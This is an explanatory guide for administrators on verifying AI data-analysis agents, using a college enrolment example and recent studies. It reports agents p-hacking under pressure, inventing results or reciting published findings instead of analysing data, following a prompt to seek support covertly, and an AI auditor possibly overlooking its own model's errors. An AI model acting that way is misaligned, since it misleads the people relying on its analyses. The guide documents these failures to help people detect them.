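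Artificial Analysis examined 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models and found that in 57% of them the model settled early on a wrong source or interpretation and stuck to it. If the question or the data make a particular misreading likely, several runs could easily make the same mistake.

Repeating an analysis can miss an error that every attempt shares. *A Design Space for Data Agents* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of the ten best teams in the 2026 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition that the researchers also organised. The winning system held five rounds of voting on which tables each task needed. In the 33 tasks that the researchers could compare with reference solutions, it left out a needed table five times, and in two of those cases the table received no votes in any round. The runner-up produced several candidate answers for each task, but they all used the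 same tables extracted from documents, so an error in one of those tables could affect every candidate.

Likewise, five runs at the college that all use the outdated programme list would probably each report a 20% fall in Biology. Agreement between runs shows that the answer is stable, but checking whether it is right requires a comparison with something outside the analysis.

### How quickly the tools are improving

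Scores on these tests have risen fast. By early December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, solving 50 of the 80 questions (62.5%) on all five attempts, compared with 43 for the leader in August. The highest average for single attempts rose from 66% to 71% over the same period.

Progress on the Data Agent Benchmark appears to be even faster. *Introducing DataBench*, by Hex, a company that sells data analysis software, reports recent scores of around 85% or more, compared with the 57% that Ma and colleagues measured. Their questions and data are public, though, so part of the increase may come from developers adjusting systems to this test.

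Hex's own test has 100 tasks set in a fictional office-supplies company, and one of them closely resembles the Biology example. The company had renamed a sales channel without updating older records, which made mobile orders seem to collapse. In 31 of 32 runs, the agent found the new name and corrected the trend. A good agent in late 2026 would therefore have a good chance of catching the BIOL error too, if it looked into the fall. But a 20% drop is less conspicuous than a collapse, and an agent counting students in 40 programmes may have no reason to look closely at one of them.

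The models did much worse where the obvious answer was plausible but wrong. On ten tasks of this kind they averaged 54%, against 75% on ordinary questions. In one task, two billing systems disagreed about which customers owed money, and only a separate record of payments showed that most had already paid. Hex also reports that models rarely check a figure just because it looks odd. In an earlier test it describes, a model explained away the refund table's mix-up of cents and dollars as partial refunds. The same models were very good at fixing such problems once a person pointed them out.

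Raising a model's effort setting did not reliably reduce errors. Claude Opus 5 scored lower at its two highest effort settings than at the one just below them, because further reasoning sometimes led it to abandon a simple correct answer. These are a vendor's results on its own platform, with another model as the judge. They suggest that an office should use specific checks and questions instead of relying on a higher effort setting.

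### Building checks into the software

Some of the checking can be automatic. Yan and colleagues built RADAR, software that sits between an agent and the data and compares each operation with what it has already recorded about the files. It works in five steps:

1. RADAR examines the files and records their columns, typical values and structure. It also notes whether it has read all of a file or only part of it.
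2. The agent submits each operation in a fixed form that names the tables it will use, the code it will run and the result it will create.
3. Before running a database query, RADAR compares it with the records. It rejects a query that uses a column that doesn't exist, or one that combines two tables without saying how their rows match.
4. After each operation, RADAR records what came out, including the number of rows. If a filter or join returns nothing, it examines the values involved and sends the agent a diagnosis.
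5. The agent revises the operation or continues, and RADAR checks the form of the final answer before accepting it.

The rule in the third step would have stopped the ranking with 25 rows. RADAR also checks the values that a query searches for. If a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a search for "United States" and shows the agent the two values. It does this only when it has a complete list of the column's values. If it has read only the first rows of the file, it lets the query run, because "United States" might appear further down.

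On the same 1,054 tasks, with the same model, silent errors fell from 405 under DS-STAR to 289 under RADAR, and the number of runs that delivered no result fell from 84 to 24. Errors in combining or reshaping data fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%, but errors in scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%.

A program can detect that "United States" is not in a column or that five rows have become 25, but it can't tell from the data whether the question was meant to include part-time students. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377 when the researchers turned off the checks and feedback, and to 409 when they instead removed the detailed first look at the files. Examining the data closely before calculating was therefore at least as useful as checking the calculation.

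RADAR cost $1.16 to run on all 104 tasks in one of the tests, compared with $6.38 for the strongest alternative. It scored 0.72 out of 1 on those tasks, close to the 0.77 that human experts scored in an earlier study, so people evidently get such questions wrong too.

The rules the paper describes would probably not reject the Biology join, because the query specifies how the rows match, its columns exist and its result is far from empty. RADAR would record 5,000 rows going in and 4,940 coming out, but the agent or a person would have to notice the difference.

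### Counting rows

Any office can do the same without special software. The analyst tells the model to print the number of rows before and after every step that filters or combines data:

The analysis script should print the number of rows and the number of different student IDs before and after each filter or join. It should also list every unmatched record, grouped by programme code. The analyst should explain each difference before continuing.

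For the college, the printout shows 5,000 rows before the join and 4,940 after it. The list of unmatched records has 60 entries, all with the code BIOL, so it shows the cause of the error as well as its size. The check takes a minute or two.

Counting distinct student IDs as well as rows can reveal errors that cancel out in the row count. Suppose a join drops 60 of 5,000 students and lists 60 others twice because they have double majors. The table still has 5,000 rows, but only 4,940 different students.

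The KDD Cup's winner used similar checks. It compared row counts when it assembled tables from documents and checked that no entity was missing. Seven of the ten best teams checked the content or completeness of what they extracted. The counts must come from the program's printed output, not from a claim in the model's answer that all records matched.

### Reconciling with the official total

Row counts can't detect students who were left out before the file was created. If the analyst exported only students whose codes appear in the programme list, the file would contain 4,940 rows from the beginning. Every later step would keep all 4,940, so the printout would show no missing rows.

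Reconciliation compares the result with an independent figure that the institution already knows to be right. For the college, this is the official student census of 15 October, which gives 5,000 students, 300 of them in Biology. The analysis gives 4,940 and 240. A hospital could use its payroll total in the same way, and a ministry could compare the contracts in an analysis with its audited accounts.

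The comparison has to be made at the level at which the decision is made. The missing students are only 1.2% of the college total, which a busy reviewer might put down to late registrations, but they are 20% of the students in Biology. Explaining every difference is also safer than accepting anything within, say, 2%, because a small overall gap can fall entirely within one programme.

The total can differ from the official figure even when the analysis is correct. For example, if the file dates from December, some students will have left since the census. The analyst should be able to identify those students, and any remaining difference still needs an explanation. The official figure must also be independent of the analysis. A dashboard that uses the same outdated programme list would give the same wrong total.

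None of the tests described here measured how many silent errors reconciliation would catch in an ordinary office. Reconciliation can't catch all of them, because an analysis can account for every student and still average the retention rates wrongly.

### Checking a sample by hand

To find such errors, someone has to follow individual records through the calculation. The checker picks some students, looks up each one in the registration system, uses the written question to work out where the student should appear, and compares this with the program's output.

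The checker has to draw the sample of Biology students from the registration system, which has all 300. A sample from the program's output, however large, will show no errors, because the output contains only the 240 students that the join kept. Ten students chosen at random from the registration system have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the missing 60.

The checker should also draw the sample mainly from the units the decision affects. Twenty students chosen from the whole college would have only about a 21% chance of including at least one of the missing 60. If the memo proposes cutting a post in Biology, the checker should sample Biology and any other programme with an unusually large change.

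The analyst should fully recalculate one figure with a calculator or a simple spreadsheet. Working out the combined retention rate for Accounting and History would immediately reveal the difference between 65% and 73%. Many administrators can't read code, so a short summary of what the program did also helps. Dutta and Moharir propose a record that lists the tables, the columns used to match them, the filters, the grouping and the formula. The program must follow this record, so the analyst should compare a few entries with the code. In their experiment, asking the model to write the record before its query raised accuracy only from 20% to 24%, which suggests that the record is mainly useful for giving a reviewer something to check.

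The three checks cover different errors:

| Error | Row counts | Official total | Hand-checked sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records missing from the file | No | Yes | Yes, if it comes from the original system |
| A join that drops or repeats students | Yes | Yes, if compared by programme | Probably |
| A wrong definition | No | Sometimes | Yes, if the checker works from the written question |
| Wrong units or arithmetic | No | Usually, for totals | Yes |
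| A number that no file supplied | No | Rarely | Only if the checker traces every input to its source |

Once the college has found the problem, the analyst adds BIOL to the programme list, records the change in the data dictionary and runs the whole analysis again, since other tables may have used the same join. Biology now has 300 students in both years. The analyst also adds a check that stops the script whenever a student has no matching programme, so that next year's change to the programme codes will produce an error message.

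## Telling a trend from chance

Suppose the example college has fixed the Biology error, reconciled its totals and checked a sample of students by hand, and every figure in the analysis is now right. The list of declining programmes can still be wrong, because anyone who searches enough correct figures will find some striking ones by chance.

### Patterns in random numbers

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a file on 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six measures of behaviour, and asking whether it contained any interesting patterns. Within minutes the agent drew a chart and reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). The number of activities rose slightly for postgraduates, and the agent suggested that they might have more flexible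 schedules.

Kucharski had invented the people, and every value in the file was random. He pointed out that the agent had compared a lot of things and asked whether the analysis was robust. The agent counted about 25 tests, corrected the p-value to 0.475 and withdrew the finding. When he asked about the same file again in a new session, the agent reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001), and that the relation between screen time and walking reversed with age and varied by occupation. Each finding came with an explanation of why it mattered.

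One file and two sessions can't show how often this happens, and asking for interesting patterns encourages the agent to find some. The demonstration shows that the agent could make the correction but didn't until a user who already knew the answer questioned it. Correction might not have helped in the second session, because multiplying the p-value of 0.0001 by 25 tests gives 0.0025, which is still significant. Either the file contained a very unlikely chance pattern, the agent had made far more than 25 comparisons, or its test did not suit the data.

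Models also find patterns in much shorter lists. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, showed five models the first five numbers of various series and asked for the rule behind each. Given 100 random series, the models answered "random" only 12.8% of the time on average. They usually gave a rule, and most of the rules did not fit the numbers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini produced rules about atomic numbers, tarot cards and telephone codes. When the prompt added that "random" was an acceptable answer, the share rose to 75.8%. These results are for 2025 models and may not hold for later ones, but the added instruction is only one sentence, and the college also has just five numbers for each programme.

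### Larger tests with no real effects

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) ran a much larger experiment to measure how often agents report a finding when there is no real effect. They simulated 100 trials, each with 2,000 participants, of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, at 6 and 12 months, and the prompt asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study.

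GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97 of the 99 trials with usable results. The rate was 88% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5. With nine outcomes at two dates, an agent that tested all 18 combinations once and reported the best result would find a significant effect in about 60% of trials, or fewer if the outcomes are correlated. GPT-6-Luna must have run more tests than that, for instance on subgroups or with different adjustments.

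The researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's analysis programs on new simulated trials that again had no real effects. The same programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about what a test with a 5% false-positive rate should give. The calculations were therefore correct, and the false findings came from choosing the analysis after seeing the results.

The prompt put some pressure on the agents, although it also told them to discuss how exploratory the finding was. Administrators apply similar pressure when they ask a model where the college could save money. Results differed on other tasks. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked for the most statistically compelling result from a real study of minimum wages, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to choose the smallest p-value from "about 30 looks", while the GPT models favoured analyses with significant results.

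*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) explains that a convincing result is evidence only if it appears more often when the effect is real than when it is absent. In one version of the employment trials, Gunsilius and colleagues added a real rise in employment of 9.6 percentage points. GPT-6-Luna then reported a significant result every time, compared with 98% of the time when there was no effect. A significant result from this agent, given this prompt, was therefore almost no evidence of a real effect. A single test chosen in advance detected the real effect 99% of the time and would give a false alarm in only about 5% of trials without one.

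In a second experiment, described in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026), four agents received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, and were free to conclude that they had found nothing. No predictor had any connection with returns in 110 of the data sets, but the agents still said that they could beat a simple average in 16% to 44% of those. A conventional test corrected for multiple comparisons gave a false alarm in 8%.

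Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent to claim success only if the result would be significant at the 5% level after allowing for every version it had tried. The table shows how this rule affected false alarms and the agents' ability to detect a weak but real predictor. Liu ran the two GPT models again without the rule for this comparison.

| Model | False alarms, no rule | False alarms, with rule | Real signals found, no rule | Real signals found, with rule |
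|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The sentence removed nearly all the false alarms, but it also made two of the models miss most real signals, whereas the conventional test found 56% of them. An office should therefore name the test and the correction it wants, because a general instruction to be strict leaves the degree of strictness up to the model.

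### Why 40 programmes produce false alarms

Suppose that none of the example college's 40 programmes has really changed, and that a model tests each one for a change in intake at the usual 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 40 find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 13%. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

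1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87, or 87%.

The expected number of false alarms is 40 × 0.05 = 2. On average, one will be a rise and the other a fall, so a college looking for programmes to cut can expect one false candidate from chance alone.

Programmes at one college are not completely independent, since a student who chooses History does not choose Accounting. The 87% is therefore approximate, but the expected number of false alarms is two whether or not the tests are independent.

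More tests produce more false alarms. A model might compare the latest year with each of the four earlier ones for new students, all students and credit hours. That makes 12 comparisons for each programme and 480 for the college's 40 programmes. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 24 false alarms are expected. An agent can run all these comparisons and keep testing until a pattern looks stable, as Fa and Culjak (2026) warn in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*.

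### Correcting for the number of tests

Two standard corrections deal with this problem. The Bonferroni correction is the simpler:

1. Count the tests.
2. Multiply each p-value by that number, and replace any result above 1 with 1.
3. Flag only the programmes whose corrected value is 0.05 or less.

Kucharski's agent applied this correction when it multiplied 0.019 by 25 to get 0.475. The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

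The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged programmes:

1. Put the p-values in order, with the smallest first.
2. Multiply each p-value by the number of tests and divide it by its rank in the list.
3. Start at the bottom of the list and move up to the first programme whose result is 0.05 or less. Flag that programme and every programme above it.

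The college can compare the 222 students who started Accounting in 2022 and 2023 with the 151 who started in 2025 and 2026. The coin-tossing method used earlier for History gives a p-value of about 0.0003. Suppose the next four programmes in the list have the p-values below, and the other 35 have larger ones.

| Rank | Programme | p-value | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accounting | 0.0003 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
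| 2 | Programme B | 0.0021 | 0.084 | 0.042 |
| 3 | Programme C | 0.0034 | 0.136 | 0.045 |
| 4 | Programme D | 0.019 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 5 | Programme E | 0.041 | 1 | 0.33 |

Without a correction, all five programmes look significant. Benjamini-Hochberg flags three of them, and Bonferroni flags only Accounting. If no programme had changed, every flag would be a false alarm. *DiPPER* (2026), a paper on statistics for microbiome research, explains that the false discovery rate in that case equals the chance of flagging anything, so both corrections give the same protection.

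Benjamini-Hochberg is the better choice for a shortlist that people will examine further, because a false alarm then wastes only some staff time. Bonferroni suits a list that leads directly to closures, but it misses real declines. If a programme's true average falls from 25 new students a year to 15, and the college compares two years before the fall with two years after it, an uncorrected test would detect the fall about 60% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests, that drops to about 15%, so a programme that isn't flagged may still be declining.

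Both corrections require a count of every programme the agent looked at, including those it never formally tested. Suppose an agent looks at charts of all 40 programmes, tests the ten that seem to be falling and multiplies their p-values by ten. It should have multiplied by 40, because it used the data to choose the ten. Gunsilius and colleagues found that, for this reason, the agents' own corrections did not make their p-values valid.

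When nobody can reconstruct that number, analysts can measure the effect of the search instead. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on many random parts of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. If the agent repeats its choice mainly when the result looks good, they raise the p-value accordingly. In an example on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis in 79 of 500 reruns where the result looked at least as strong as the original, and in 32 of 500 where it looked weaker. This raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. In the simulated employment trials, the method cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but it needed 640 reruns for each finding, which is too many for most offices.

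Even a corrected p-value does not settle whether a trend is real. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude treated results on either side of 0.05 as fundamentally different, even though p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are practically the same evidence. Academic researchers make the same mistake. Adding the American Statistical Association's guidance on p-values to the prompt did not help and may have made things worse. Newer models may do better, but a table showing the size of each change and its confidence interval is safer than a list of programmes labelled "significant" and "not significant".

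### How much a small programme varies

A memo that only lists percentage changes, like the college's first one, does not test whether those changes could be due to chance. Most of its false alarms come from small programmes, and the Poisson distribution can be used to calculate how many to expect.

The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events, such as how many applicants choose History when each has a small chance of doing so. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the average, so chance typically moves a count that averages 25 by about 5.

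Comparing two years involves chance twice, because last year's count was also partly luck. To combine them, the analyst squares the two standard deviations, adds them and takes the square root:

√(25 + 25) = √50 ≈ 7.1.

Suppose the intake falls by 28%, from 25 to 18. That fall of 7 students is only about one standard deviation of the yearly difference. Chance alone will produce a fall of at least 7 students in about 18% of years in a programme of this size. A fall of two standard deviations would be about 14 students, from 25 to 11. In a programme with 250 new students, a 28% fall is more than three standard deviations.

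A percentage rule can also flag programmes that shrank only by chance. Suppose 20 of the college's programmes each average 25 students and none has an underlying trend. In a typical year, four or five of them will still fall by 20% or more. The rewritten question in the college's plan compares two-year averages, which reduces the number flagged to about three. The 20% threshold is useful for deciding which changes are large enough to matter, but the college needs a separate test of whether chance could explain them.

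Real intakes can vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts. Friends may apply together, or one enthusiastic teacher at a local school may send six students one year and none the next. Some programmes' intakes vary less because they have a fixed number of places and a waiting list. An office with ten years of counts can compare their standard deviation with the square root of their average and use the larger.

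### Why the worst programmes recover

Choosing the programmes with the lowest intakes creates another false trend. If the same 20 programmes all have a true average intake of 25 students, the lowest five in any year will average about 19. They are lowest only by chance, so the next year the same five will average about 25, a rise of roughly 30%.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can make whatever the college does look effective. If the college advertises the five programmes, the campaign will seem to have brought each one six extra students. If it replaces their directors, the new directors will seem to be very good at recruitment. A model that compares the intakes before and after will calculate the rise correctly, and may well add a plausible explanation for it. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models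 are more inclined than people to infer causal stories from ambiguous scenarios.

Most colleges have some programmes that had bad luck and others in real decline, so the worst five will usually recover only partly. Picking the worst five also exaggerates any real decline, because a declining programme is more likely to be among them in a year when it also had bad luck.

The college can avoid this error by using different years to choose programmes and to measure them. It could pick the five lowest programmes from the 2025 figures and then look at their intakes in 2026. A programme that is still low in 2026 is less likely to have been picked because of one bad year. A fair test of an advertising campaign also needs a comparison group. The college could take ten low programmes and advertise five of them, chosen at random. Regression to the mean will raise both groups by about the same amount,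 so any extra rise in the advertised group is better evidence that the campaign worked.

### Choosing a test that suits the data

A p-value also depends on the statistical method, and models often choose an unsuitable one. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from published economics and biology papers and from medical statistics teaching materials. In each task, an agent receives a research question, a data set and a description of the data, but no method. It must choose a test, run it in the statistical language R, and report a p-value and a conclusion. The researchers reran the original analyses to obtain the correct answers, and experts checked every task.

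The 222 hard tasks require a method with careful assumptions or contain deliberately damaged data. The other 203 are easier. The table gives the average success rate for a single attempt. In the last two columns, an attempt counts as a success only if its p-value is also close to the correct one.

| Model | Right conclusion, easy | Right conclusion, hard | With right p-value, easy | With right p-value, hard |
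|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 58.3% | 64.7% | 30.5% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 65.8% | 64.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 82.8% | 58.4% | 46.1% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 46.8% | 54.2% | 26.3% |

The conclusion has only two possible answers, significant or not, so 58% on the hard tasks is not much better than tossing a coin. The stricter scores probably understate the models' ability somewhat, because more than one method can be reasonable for the same question. Newer models are available.

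Fisher-R1 is a small model that the researchers trained for statistical testing. They examined the remaining errors of an even smaller version and found that most came from the choice of method or analysis, or from the handling of damaged data. They found no case in which the method and records were right but the p-value was wrong. The agents' programs in the employment trials also calculated correctly.

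One analysis tested whether the number of mutations in a tumour was related to the share of cancer cells in the sample. The data contained a few outliers, values far from all the others. GPT-5.4 identified them but still used linear regression, which fits a straight line and gives outliers a strong influence, and it reported a highly significant relation. Fisher-R1 used a Spearman test, which replaces each value with its rank, and correctly found no significant relation.

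The same thing can happen with only six programmes. Suppose the college wants to know whether advertising brings in students:

| Programme | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising (thousands of dollars) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 40 |
| Change in new students | +1 | −2 | +2 | −1 | 0 | +15 |

The ordinary correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.97, with a p-value of about 0.002. Without programme F it is −0.10, so the whole relation comes from that one programme, which may have grown for some other reason. The Spearman correlation for all six is only 0.37, which is far from significant with so few programmes. A scatter plot would have shown the problem, so an administrator should ask for one whenever a memo states that two things are related. The administrator can also ask whether the result holds without the most extreme point. GPT-5.4's mistake shows that a model's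 answer can include a warning about outliers even when the model hasn't dealt with them.

P-Bench gives the agent one hypothesis at a time, and Miao and colleagues note that it does not test corrections for multiple comparisons, so a high score on it would not show that a model can safely search 40 programmes for declines.

### Checks to ask for

The analyst should have the script print one row for every combination of programme, measure and period it examined, including those that showed no pattern. A reader can then count how many patterns were tried without relying on the model's summary. The count should also include earlier versions of the analysis and any charts that the model or the analyst used to decide what to test.

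The memo should give each change as a number of students and as a percentage, with a confidence interval, the original and corrected p-values, the correction used and the number of tests. Asking the model how confident it is cannot replace these figures. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to predict how often a repeat of an analysis would give a more positive answer. Its predictions were only moderately related to the actual results on real data, and almost unrelated on data with no signal.

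**A trial on random data.** Rewolinski and colleagues also describe a check that an office can adapt. They shuffled each column separately, which destroys any relation between the columns, and gave the shuffled data to the same agent that analysed the real data. The agent sometimes still reported a strong relation, either because it misunderstood statistical significance or because it ran several tests and relied on the lowest p-value. On a question about Californian schools, it leaned towards "yes" with the real data, but its answers overlapped too much with those it gave on shuffled data to trust that "yes".

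The college could make ten copies of its file and, in each, replace every programme's counts with random ones around that programme's average. The analyst would then ask the model the same question about each copy, in a new conversation and without saying that the numbers are random. If the model labels about seven programmes as "declining" in each copy, the seven in the original memo are little evidence of real decline.

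More years of data make it easier to tell a trend from chance. A fall from 25 to 18 between two single years is about one standard deviation. If the college has ten years of data, the same fall between the average of the first five years and that of the last five is about 2.2 standard deviations. But longer averages can hide a recent change, and the analyst has to check that the programme's definition stayed the same throughout.

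Extra years also help with judging a steady fall like Accounting's. If nothing is changing, five yearly counts will each be lower than the last about once in 120 times. Among 40 programmes, there is a 28% chance that at least one will show this pattern. With seven years of counts, that chance drops below 1%. For Accounting, the size of the fall is already stronger evidence than its steadiness.

Factories use control charts to separate normal variation from a real change, and the charts work well for administrators who don't want to read p-values. The analyst plots the count for each year, then draws a line at the average of some earlier years and two more lines three standard deviations above and below it. A count between the outer lines is compatible with ordinary variation, and a count outside them needs an explanation. If the college knows the averages well, 40 such charts will together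 produce about one false alarm every ten years.

The table uses 2022 to 2024 as the earlier years and takes the square root of the average as the standard deviation.

| Series | Average, 2022–2024 | Lower and upper lines | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 105 | 74 and 136 | 81 | 70 (below) |
| History | 25 | 10 and 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Media Studies, without Film | 64 | 40 and 88 | 34 (below) | 33 (below) |
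| Media Studies, with Film | 64 | 40 and 88 | 63 | 65 |

Three years of data are few for calculating an average, and the lines would be more reliable with ten. Accounting's numbers were already falling in those years, which lowers its average and delays the signal until 2026. History's 20 students are well inside the lines, so the chart doesn't show that the programme is declining, although a slow decline in such a small programme could take years to cross a line. The counts for Media Studies without Film are far too low to be chance, but the new programme code caused them. When a count falls outside the lines, the college should look for a cause, starting with the data dictionary.

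## Testing whether another reasonable analysis agrees

The number of new History students at the example college fell by 17% between 2022 and 2026 if the analyst compares only the first and last years. A straight line fitted to all five years gives a fall of 11%. Comparing 2026 with the average of the four earlier years gives a fall of 24%, and comparing the first two years with the last two gives 6%. Comparing the average for the first three years with the average for the last two gives no change. All five calculations are correct, and an analyst could defend any of them to a committee.

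A specification is one full set of analytic choices, including which records, variables, adjustments and statistical method to use. Seven choices with three options each allow 3⁷ = 2,187 specifications. Academic studies usually involve more than seven choices. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) examined 324 finance papers, and the median paper had 26 choices with 215 options among them.

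Analysing one programme in many ways can produce different figures, and collecting more data may not help. A larger intake would narrow the confidence interval around each figure, but the figures could still differ because they measure slightly different things. This problem is distinct from the false alarms in a search of 40 programmes, which come from applying the same analysis to many programmes.

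In an experiment reported in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an AI agent typically fitted 100 specifications in about 15 minutes for $1.68. A dean can now ask for new versions of an analysis until one supports the decision they want, without making a mistake or inventing a number. They could choose a version that shows a fall of 24% to justify closing History, or one that shows no change to justify keeping it.

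### How much analysts disagree

Researchers knew about this problem before they had AI agents. In a 2018 study, 29 teams received the same data on soccer referees and tested whether dark-skinned players get more red cards. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents the soccer data, data from a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and data from American election surveys. Each agent received a hypothesis and an exact definition of the quantity to estimate, and made all the other choices itself. The researchers used four models and five roles, for a total of 4,946 runs. The survey hypothesis was that people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The estimates ranged from negative to positive, even among runs that had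 passed a check for valid methods.

A few choices often cause most of the disagreement. In Gao and Xiao (2026), *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 150 agents independently answered six questions about trading in a large American investment fund. One question was how trading volume had changed over ten years. Some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares, and City Journal reports that the two measures gave changes in opposite directions. The choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variation between the agents. The middle half of all estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but among agents that used the same measure it spanned at most 0.25.

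In the 324 finance papers, a single choice decided the result for 16% of the claims about the direction of an effect. The definition of the outcome was the most influential choice more often than any other. A reviewer with little time should therefore check how the analysis defines the outcome before asking about the statistical method.

### How instructions change the result

Bertran and colleagues tested how far the wording of a request could change an agent's conclusion. They varied the agent's role and kept the data and hypothesis the same. A second model audited every run and excluded those with serious errors of method.

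| Role | The instruction in general terms | Runs excluded by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Expect the hypothesis to be false | 21% |
| Neutral | No expectation | 23% |
| Supportive | Expect the hypothesis to be true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | Find support at any cost, and keep quiet about this aim | 57% |

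Runs in the most insistent role supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than runs in the sceptical role, depending on the data set. Excluding the flawed runs narrowed this gap but did not close it. The difference between the sceptical and supportive roles, which were given an expectation but not told to search, was modest.

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues reached a similar result in a February 2026 working paper, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a low enough p-value. They ran 640 analyses based on four studies that had found no clear effect, so a large estimate would suggest that the instructions had influenced the agent. Neutral requests and mild pushes in one direction changed the estimates only a little, while explicit pressure could inflate them.

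Miao and colleagues found a much larger effect from belief alone. They gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions, including whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and none to reach a particular result. Agents given anti-immigration views tended to report that immigration lowers support, while those given pro-immigration views tended to report that it raises support. On average, the two groups' estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. Human research teams with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same data.

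The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relation with welfare attitudes. The two groups of agents still differed by 0.8 points, so this gap must have come from the agents' choices.

The studies gave the agents different amounts of searching to do, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Miao and colleagues required ten rounds of ten specifications, reminded the agents of their perspective in every round, and had each agent pick one of its 100 results to report. In the first round, the opposing groups had nearly identical results. The gap grew as the agents decided what to try next, and again when they picked a final result. One agent with anti-immigration views treated a small negative estimate as a finding, while an agent with pro-immigration views attributed nearly the same estimate to differences between countries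 and adjusted for them.

A belief therefore seems to matter little for a first analysis and more with each revision, which would explain why the studies differ. A difference in the strength of the belief is a less likely explanation, because the supportive agents in the study by Bertran and colleagues were also supposed to be convinced already. However, *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (2026) describes another experiment on the immigration question, in which anti-immigration roles changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or final verdicts.

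Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, distinguish a model's ability to reach correct conclusions from its "integrity", the stability of its conclusions when someone adds irrelevant cues about the desired outcome. An office can test its tool for integrity by running the same question several times with a remark that the board expects decline, and several times with a remark that it expects growth. If the percentages differ between the two batches, the analyst should be especially careful about what the prompt reveals. The test should include a few rounds of "try another approach", because Miao and colleagues saw the gap appear in those rounds.

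### What an AI auditor can catch

An obvious safeguard is to have a second model check the first. Bertran and colleagues added an auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because in early trials some agents invented their results and others repeated published findings from memory instead of analysing the file. The auditor read the complete record of each run, including the code and its output, and scored it on 13 aspects of method. It passed 67% of the runs.

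The auditor was most useful against crude pressure, where it rejected more than half the runs. It did not consistently catch a simpler error, in which an agent confused the direction of its result, for example by calling a hypothesis supported when the estimate pointed the other way. This happened in under 1% of analyses, and the researchers corrected it with a short script that compared the sign of the estimate with the hypothesis. An office should likewise use ordinary code for any check that code can do.

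The auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it excluded only 5% of that model's neutral runs, compared with 19% to 29% for the other three models. Sonnet's analyses may have been better, or the auditor may have overlooked the kinds of error that it would make itself. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Miao and colleagues used an AI reviewer from a different company, and it passed 86% of the 160 final reports. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 reports, three reviewers to each, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs, so reports with opposite conclusions looked equally sound. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary office would see, because another agent had already looked for errors and repaired some of the statistics. The human reviewers agreed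 only weakly about which reports were flawed.

All these reviewers saw a summary of one finished analysis, about as detailed as a published article. Such a summary does not mention the 99 specifications that the agent left out. Reports also omit some of the decisions made in the code. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared the code and reports of 204 of the soccer runs and found that the reports included only about 64% of these decisions, compared with about 53% for the human teams.

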